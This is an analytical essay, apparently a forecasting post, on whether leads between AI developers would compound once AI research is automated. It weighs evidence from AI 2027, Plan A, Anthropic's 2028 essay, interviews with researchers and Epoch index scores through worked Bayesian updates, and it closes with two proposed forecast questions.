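The authors acknowledge a limit on such gaps. If human researchers would run out of improvements in five to ten years, AI systems working 100 times as fast would exhaust them in 18 to 37 days. The gap to a rival two months behind would then be large but short-lived, as with the earlier ceiling on software progress. The gap would last longer if the leader found a new kind of system with more room to improve, which the authors think is possible for Agent-5.

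### Why catching up could take longer than the lag

The four-to-eight-month lag and 12-month catch-up time in Gan's model are estimates for Chinese developers from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo argued that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress. That would explain why the catch-up time is longer than the lag, because Gan's equation gives this result for a follower that relies on the leader's progress.

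Kokotajlo concludes that slowing the United States would slow China too. Gan's equation only partly supports this. If the leader halves its pace, the follower described earlier, which gets 80% of its progress from copying, eventually halves its pace too. But the capability gap shrinks from 6 units to about 2.3, and the lag shrinks from six months to four and a half.

In July the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far better than people at every intellectual task) from 2030 to 2040. Governments in the plan also pause AI development at the level of top human experts, and companies in several countries reach that level and compete to sell much the same product. The group recommends the plan and gives it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that other companies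 and countries would naturally catch up if nobody set off an intelligence explosion and every developer published its research. He expects much larger gaps if developers keep their research secret and let an intelligence explosion happen.

The plan also depends on how far a secret project could get with few chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group thinks inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive strategic advantage. Gan's assumption that quadrupling the chips doubles the pace gives a similar estimate. With 1.5% of its chips, a country would move at about 12% of its full pace, so an explosion that would take one year with all of them would take about eight.

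### What AI researchers told interviewers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profit organisations. The interviewers found participants through published papers, conference workshops, personal contacts and recommendations from other participants, so the sample was not random.

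None of the 14 core questions asked how far ahead a leader would get. The closest one asked whether companies would release AI systems that can significantly speed up AI research or keep them for themselves. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep them, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, such as that it would vary by company. The paper's abstract reports a higher share, 17 of 25, for a broader statement that also covers systems reserved for governments, so the share depends on how the answers were sorted. Claude did much of the sorting, and the first author alone devised the themes.

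The reasons people gave matter more than the exact share, because they show which causes of closeness might weaken:

- Twelve people mentioned protecting a competitive advantage. A company that sold its research system would also be speeding up its rivals.
- Ten mentioned scarce computing power. One thought $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries, which would make it more valuable inside the company than on sale.
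- Six mentioned the risk that others would copy or misuse the system. A PhD student expected companies to train a large model, keep it private, and sell smaller models distilled from it.

On the other side, ten people thought companies would have to sell their best systems to satisfy investors. A startup founder said the leading laboratories "need to raise another \$20 billion every year", which is hard to do without growing revenue. Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues have grown a great deal since then, which may have weakened that argument, because a company with more income of its own can better afford to hold a model back.

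Six of the 25 raised the concentration of power. They worried that whoever first automated AI research would speed up too quickly for anyone else to catch up, which is the compounding hypothesis. Three thought companies could not keep an advantage, because staff change employers, spies steal secrets, and several teams make the same discovery at about the same time. These counts include only people who raised a point themselves in an open conversation, so more might have agreed if asked.

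A professor at a Chinese university told the interviewers that Chinese companies are "very application oriented" and want to make money from AI, and that few people in China take an intelligence explosion seriously. If that is true of the leading Chinese laboratories, they might automate research later than one would expect from their public models. The lead used in the growth equations would then be longer than the four to eight months between the models. But this is one person's impression from 2025, and Chinese companies' priorities may have changed.

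### Anthropic's 12-to-24-month lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible states of the competition between the United States and China in 2028, by which time the company expects AI to have enormous economic and military effects. American models were at least several months ahead in May 2026, when Anthropic published it. The company thinks the United States might be able to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by acting quickly.

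Anthropic argues that more computing power lets a developer run more experiments and find more algorithmic improvements, which in turn let it get more out of its chips. As AI systems do more of the research, Anthropic expects this feedback to strengthen until an advantage in chips becomes "a durable lead in AI itself". It cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its export controls.

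Anthropic gives no calculation for its estimate of a 12-to-24-month lead, but Gan's assumption about chips provides a rough check. Eleven times the computing power would make the leader about 3.3 times as fast. If both kept a steady pace, a Chinese sector that started six months behind and copied nothing would be about 23 months behind after two years. It would be only 12 months behind if it moved at three-quarters of the leader's speed, which it could do by getting about 60% of its progress from copying. A 24-month lead would therefore require copying almost to stop, but a 12-month lead could occur even with a good deal of it. At the recent pace of progress, leads of 12 to 24 months would equal 15 to 30 points on Epoch's index. The best Chinese model was about 5 points behind in August 2026.

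The second scenario is quoted less often but is more relevant to automation. In it, American policy does not change, and Chinese models in 2028 are only a few months behind. Chinese laboratories keep close by smuggling chips, renting data centres abroad and distilling American models. They also use American models as research tools, which would let a follower benefit from the leader's automated research. So Anthropic does not expect automation alone to produce a large lead, at least by 2028. Kokotajlo and his co-authors, by contrast, expect the gap to grow unless governments intervene.

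The company has a strong commercial interest in this. It supports tighter chip controls, penalties for distilling American models and government help in exporting American AI, all of which would hurt its Chinese competitors or help it find customers. A scenario in which the lead is valuable and easy to lose is also the most likely to persuade legislators to act. There is better evidence for the loopholes than for the forecast. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting \$2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and the *Financial Times* has reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train models on restricted chips in South-East Asia. That evidence shows how Chinese laboratories get computing power, but not how far behind they would fall without it.

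### Doubts about a runaway leader

In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), Max Harms objected to treating one company as a lone front-runner. He expects "slipstream effects" to keep rivals close, as researchers change jobs and talk at parties, companies publish results, and some rivals spy. He noted that OpenAI was once clearly ahead and no longer was.

One of the scenario's authors replied that the race had turned out closer than expected, which counted against that part of the story. The author still thought that one company would probably lead by a couple of months within a few years, because unusually close races tend not to stay so close. However, it is hard to say how close the race usually is, since no other model has led for nearly as long as GPT-4 did.

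How well Harms's argument holds after automation may depend on which research skills AI systems learn last. Fifteen of the people Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. If companies still need people to do that, those people will know which ideas worked and can take that knowledge to a rival. Relying on people would also slow the leader down.

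In 16 of the 25 interviews, people raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned limited computing power, although some saw it as an engineering problem that developers could solve, and five mentioned a shortage of good data. Only two dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. People usually disagreed about how fast it would do so, and slower improvement would give rivals more time to match each advance.

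Even a very large capability gap might not let the leader dominate. Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good, and says that China could overcome a deficit in AI capability by using AI more widely in its economy and security services. Economic dominance would also take time. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, and it takes ten years for America's to become about nine times the size of China's. Both growth rates are far beyond anything on record.

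Military software could matter much sooner. Anthropic thinks a government could deploy, within weeks, a new capability for finding security flaws or directing drone swarms. In *AI 2027*, American officials wonder whether a six-month lead in cyberwarfare would leave an opponent defenceless. But they don't treat their own lead as secure, and they draw up plans to seize rival companies' data centres and bomb Chinese ones. Whether a leader could dominate therefore depends a lot on whether software alone can disable a rival's weapons or its AI research, and none of these forecasts settles that.

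### How independent these expectations are

These views come from fewer sources than it seems. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, co-wrote *AI 2027* and some of Plan A. Gan's model starts from the AI Futures Project's estimates, so his results can't confirm them. Field and colleagues asked interviewees whether they had read *AI 2027*, and described it to those who had not, before asking about feedback loops and intelligence explosions. Some of the answers may therefore be reactions to the story.

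Many of the people with the best information also have something to gain. Eleven of the 25 interviewees worked at a leading AI company or used to. Sceptics in the study said that these companies have reason to exaggerate to please investors. One PhD student described the opposite incentive in academia, where people who raise the possibility of an intelligence explosion risk looking like cranks. Company staff may know more about how fast research is moving, but they would mostly be guessing about what their rivals have.

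Some of the lags forecast in *AI 2027* can now be checked. The scenario put DeepCent about six months behind in early 2026, and Epoch's estimates for Chinese and open-weight models at about that time range from four to seven months. It put OpenBrain's other rivals three to nine months behind in late 2025. Google had fallen that far behind by August 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level. *AI 2027* was therefore about right on the Chinese lag but overestimated the lead at the top.

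Those early lags mostly continued existing trends, so they are little evidence of how well the scenario predicts gaps after automation. The next predicted lag is in July 2027, when OpenBrain's American rivals should be releasing models about as good as the one it was using privately in January. To check that, outsiders would need to know what the real leader was running internally six months earlier.

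## How much present closeness should change a forecast

Outsiders cannot yet check the lag that *AI 2027* gives for July 2027. Until they can, the main evidence is that rivals are close now, and forecasters have to decide how much weight to give it.

### A worked update

A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. To update a belief, we multiply its odds by this ratio. If the observation is equally probable under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1 and the belief should not change.

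Close rivals before automation are likely under both hypotheses, so closeness today is only weak evidence about which is right. Nobody can measure the probabilities, but as an illustration, closeness might be 90% likely under persistence and 70% likely under compounding. The second figure is lower because, if compounding is right, partial automation might already have widened the gaps.

A forecaster who gives compounding a 50% chance starts with odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying by 70/90 gives odds of 0.78 to 1, or a probability of about 44%.

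Suppose the forecaster also learns that gaps did not widen while automation rose (the share of Anthropic's research led by Claude went from under 1% to 26% in six months). If this is 50% likely under compounding and 80% likely under persistence, the odds of compounding fall to 0.49 to 1, or a probability of about 33%.

The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Belief in compounding after closeness | After learning that gaps did not widen |
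|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 33% |
| Forecaster starts at 20% | 16% | 11% |
| Forecaster starts at 80% | 76% | 66% |
| Closeness is 90% likely under both hypotheses | 50% | 38% |
| Steady gaps are 75% likely under compounding | 44% | 42% |
| Steady gaps are 20% likely under compounding | 44% | 16% |

Two people who start at 20% and 80% can see the same scores, update correctly and still end up 55 percentage points apart. The result also depends heavily on how much the gaps should have widened by now if the compounding hypothesis is true. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the expected widening is very small, because the lead is about a month and even a doubled pace would add only about one index point to the gap. The 75% figure fits them best. The 50% figure fits developers about six months behind, but only if the public frontier had already sped up, and by August 2026 it had not. I would therefore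 put the final belief nearer 40% than 33%.

Public rankings suggest that the gaps between developers have shrunk, which should be even less likely than steady gaps if leads compound. Using LM Arena data on 422 models from 59 organisations, Raman and colleagues found that the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53% from July 2024 to September 2026, and the gap to the fiftieth-ranked model fell by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. However, about 19 of those 26 months came before February 2026, when Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research. New developers also kept entering, and the tenth-best model is usually closer to the top in a larger field, even if nobody has caught up.

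Coding agents give a more direct test because they speed up AI research. If a better agent helps its owner build an even better one, the company with the best agent should have pulled away. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes Anthropic's Claude Code as the almost undisputed leader among coding agents, yet OpenAI's GPT-5.5 roughly caught up with Anthropic's public flagship, Claude Opus 4.7, in spring 2026. This is evidence against strong compounding at the level of automation companies had reached by then. The evidence is limited, though, because Anthropic was reserving the stronger Mythos Preview for selected partners and selling Claude Code instead of keeping it for itself.

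### Observations that share a cause

Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if, under each hypothesis, closeness does not make steady gaps any more or less likely. Closeness probably does make them more likely, because secrecy could produce both. If leaders keep their best models private, public scores will show close rivals and steady gaps whatever is happening inside the companies. That secrecy is realistic, since most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to keep models private increasingly.

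Suppose there is a 40% chance that public scores hide the real gaps, in which case we would be certain to see both closeness and steady gaps. To keep the overall probability of each observation unchanged, closeness must be 50% likely and steady gaps 17% likely under compounding when the scores are informative. The probability of seeing both under compounding is then 40% + 60% × 50% × 17%, or about 45%. The same calculation gives about 73% under persistence. The belief in compounding falls from 50% to 38%, instead of to 33%.

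Forecasters could make a much larger error by counting every change of leader on Epoch's index as separate evidence. The lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. If each change were 10% less likely under compounding and all were independent, together they would lower the probability of compounding from 50% to 14%. But a few companies with similar budgets and methods produced all 17, so together they provide little more evidence than one change would.

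### The starting lead and the rule by which it grows

The gap after AI research is automated depends on how far ahead the leader is when automation begins and on how that lead turns into a capability gap afterwards. The closeness of today's developers is strong evidence about the size of the lead when automation begins, but weak evidence about how it will turn into a capability gap.

If OpenAI and Anthropic were really 12 months apart, public scores would put them a few weeks apart only if the leader had hidden almost a year of progress, which might have a 2% chance. If they were really one month apart, such scores might have a 50% chance. The scores therefore favour a one-month lead over a 12-month lead by 25 to 1. In the worked example, the same closeness favoured persistence over compounding by only 9 to 7.

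Suppose we want the probability that the leader's software becomes at least ten times as efficient as its closest rival's. We assume that research runs ten times as fast, as in the earlier example, and that returns to research effort are exactly 1. A two-month lead is then just enough to produce a tenfold gap if leads compound, but even a 12-month lead produces only a fourfold gap if gaps persist. A forecaster who knows nothing about today's race might consider every lead from zero to 12 months equally likely, while one who has seen the public scores might narrow that range to zero to three months.

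| What the forecaster takes into account | Chance that the lead is at least two months | Belief in compounding | Chance of a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about today's race | 83% | 50% | 42% |
| Only the evidence on the growth rule | 83% | 33% | 27% |
| Only the evidence on the starting lead | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| Both | 33% | 33% | 11% |

For the two leading companies, most of the fall comes from the starting lead. A forecaster who is undecided about whether leads compound can still lower the chance of a tenfold gap between them from 42% to 17%. The best Chinese and open-weight developers are probably four to eight months behind, so their lag almost certainly exceeds two months, and the forecast for them depends almost entirely on how leads grow.

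The table also treats the lead in public models as the lead in automating research, though two companies with equally good models could automate research months apart.

Copying can make the starting lead less important over time. Gan's formula for the settled gap does not include the starting gap, and in Sytsma's model the length of the head start barely affected whether a lead faded. Closeness alone also does not show how fast a follower copies.

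Raman and colleagues measured a kind of catching up. A developer that was 10 points further behind the leader in one category of LM Arena, such as mathematics or coding, gained about 4.8 points more there at its next release. They tested whether this was only unusually low scores returning to normal, and concluded that noise alone did not explain it. With a release every six months, the catch-up rate would be about 11% a month, close to the 10.6% in Gan's calibration. The agreement may well be luck, because the LM Arena figure also includes the effect of developers moving their own effort towards weak areas.

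The same paper offers a mathematical explanation for why rivals converge. It assumes diminishing returns, so each further unit of investment adds less capability, and it assumes that trailing developers have more room to improve than leaders. Under those conditions the gaps shrink to zero. Today's convergence fits this model, but the compounding hypothesis is that automated research would suspend diminishing returns, at least for a while. The model's fit while people do the research is therefore weak evidence that gaps will also shrink once research is automated.

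Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues against a decisive strategic advantage partly because the gap between American and Chinese frontier models narrowed from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three, even as the United States tightened its controls on chip exports. Two or three months is shorter than most of the estimates from Epoch and others. Even if that estimate is right, the narrowing is mainly evidence about the starting lead and about how well export controls have worked while people do the research. The essay also points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, but Kokotajlo used the same four years as evidence that rivals copy slowly even when they have good spies.

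### A theory that predicts change only after a threshold

Critics can object that the compounding hypothesis cannot be tested before AI research is fully automated. If leads start to compound only after that point, then close rivals, shrinking gaps and frequent changes of leader before it are all consistent with the hypothesis.

Some versions of the sudden-takeoff view predict nearly the same near-term results as a gradual takeoff. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, Yudkowsky compared transformative AI to the nuclear bomb, which a country either has or doesn't have, with no slightly worse bomb coming first as a warning. Scott Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society, though the rate of progress is the same. When Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who argued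 for a gradual takeoff, offered to bet on almost any question about AI in the near future, Yudkowsky replied that both of them would mostly extend the same trend lines until the end came. If so, near-term results have a likelihood ratio of about 1 between the two views.

Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. He expected the world economy, which now doubles about every 25 years, to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. The order of those doublings would show whether takeoff was gradual, but not which company was ahead.

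Some evidence still supports taking a late, sharp change seriously. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power could support the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million expert researchers, while leading companies employ thousands of people. In Tadepalli's main case, using Forethought's middle value for the gain from a larger workforce, research could run at most 1.7 times as fast when AI does half the tasks, about 6 times as fast when it does 90%, and about 35 times as fast when it does 99%. Most of the speed-up would come with the last few tasks. Field and colleagues found a similar pattern in expectations. Their interviewees largely agreed on how AI would develop until it could do research autonomously, but disagreed about what would follow.

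The best response to the objection is to split compounding into two versions. In the gradual version, leads start to grow as soon as automation speeds up research. In the threshold version, nothing changes until automation is almost complete. Suppose the 50% starting belief in compounding is 30% for the gradual version and 20% for the threshold version. Steady gaps are 30% likely under the gradual version and 80% likely under the threshold version, the same as under persistence. The weighted average is the 50% used in the worked example, so the total again falls to 33%. But the gradual version falls from 30% to 12%, while the threshold version barely changes, from 20% to about 21%.

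If more periods passed without any widening, the gradual version would keep losing probability, but the total could never fall below about 24%. What remained would be belief in the threshold version, which no evidence from partial automation could change. A forecaster should therefore decide how much probability to give the threshold version by judging the arguments for it, including Christiano's, before counting any new data. It gains no support from the fact that such data can't rule it out.

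The gradual version has consequences that outsiders or auditors could look for during partial automation:

- The gap between the leaders and developers six months behind should grow in proportion to the leaders' pace.
- The leader should reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance faster than its rivals do. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest tracking this reduction every year, and companies could report it separately.
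- Followers that lose access to a leader's best models should fall behind faster than they did before.

If all three clearly failed while research was running several times as fast, the gradual version would be very unlikely. Efficiency would be the hardest to measure; Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect that measuring it well may require companies to train and test new systems.

### Failed forecasts of a runaway leader

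A different objection is that people have wrongly predicted runaway AI projects before, so this prediction deserves less belief. Yudkowsky's "brain in a box in a basement" is one example, since large companies built today's leading systems. Another is a pitch in which, according to AIwire (2023), Anthropic told investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

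Anthropic's pitch gave no measure for scoring its forecast, and the company was trying to raise $300 million at the time. If Anthropic meant that a single company would be out of reach, the evidence so far is against it, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all led a major index since the start of 2025. The forecast has done better if Anthropic meant that a small group would pull away from everyone else, since those three companies remain at the top and Mistral has dropped well behind. The later models that would settle the question are only now appearing.

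Failed forecasts should lower our trust in the people who made them, and therefore in their other predictions. Suppose a forecaster would put the probability of compounding at 60% if its advocates had good judgement about AI and 35% if they didn't, and considers both equally likely. If good judges would make one such failed forecast 40% of the time and poor judges 90% of the time, the chance that the advocates have good judgement falls from 50% to 31%. The forecaster's overall probability of compounding then falls from about 48% to about 43%. Several failures would matter more, but only if they didn't all come from the same assumption.

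The failures also only partly test the present hypothesis. Yudkowsky's basement project relied on a small team finding a decisive insight, and Anthropic's pitch relied on the best models giving their developer a lasting lead. Neither forecast depended on AI systems doing all of a company's research, which has not happened yet. The base rate of failure also depends on which past cases we count. Astral Codex Ten calls this kind of argument, in which each side offers its own comparisons, "reference class tennis". Yudkowsky cites Bitcoin, the Wright brothers and AlphaGo as examples of sudden progress, while Christiano cites ships, computers and chess engines as examples of gradual progress. People who doubted rapid progress have also made wrong forecasts, as Hanson did when he dismissed systems that learn from raw data.

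### Two questions to forecast

Chan and colleagues note that an intelligence explosion is hard to define precisely, and they leave the definition to future work. Forecasters can avoid this problem by asking about gaps between developers, which can be measured on a public scale. We start both questions from the 33% in the worked example, which combines 12% on the gradual version and 21% on the threshold version.

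**If the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index on 31 December 2027 is at least 30 points above the top score on 31 December 2026, will the best open-weight model have trailed the best closed model by an average of at least 12 points from 1 July to 31 December 2027?**

The question is void unless the public frontier rises by at least 30 points, which would be twice its recent pace. A six-month lag would then produce a gap of about 15 points if leads compound and about 8 if gaps persist. A gap of 12 points would fall between these two and above Epoch's 90% interval of 7 to 11 for early 2026. Because Epoch sometimes refits the scale, all the scores should come from the edition available on the last day. LM Arena would be a worse measure, because new entrants can shrink the distance between ranks.

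Suppose a yes is 80% likely under the gradual version and 15% likely under the others. A yes would then raise the probability of compounding from 33% to 55%, and a no would lower it to 26%. A no would be weaker evidence if the leaders were visibly holding back their best models.

**Within 12 months of the day when any developer first reports that AI leads at least 90% of its AI research, will one company's best public model score at least 8 points above every other company's best on the Epoch Capabilities Index for 90 days in a row?**

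The question is void unless the report uses the measure that Anthropic published in September 2026, which counts work that AI does while people supervise, and appears by 31 December 2028. That deadline leaves some time after mid-2028, when AI might complete research projects lasting months, according to extrapolations that Chan and colleagues cite. In Tadepalli's main case, research could then run up to six times as fast, and a lead of just over a month would be enough for an 8-point gap if leads compound. The 90-day requirement excludes short-lived leads like the one OpenAI held in spring 2026.

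Suppose a yes is 60% likely under both versions of compounding, since automation would be nearly complete, and 10% likely under persistence. A yes would then raise the probability of compounding from 33% to 74%, and a no would lower it to 18%. The answer could therefore change the probability of the threshold version, while steady gaps before then cannot.
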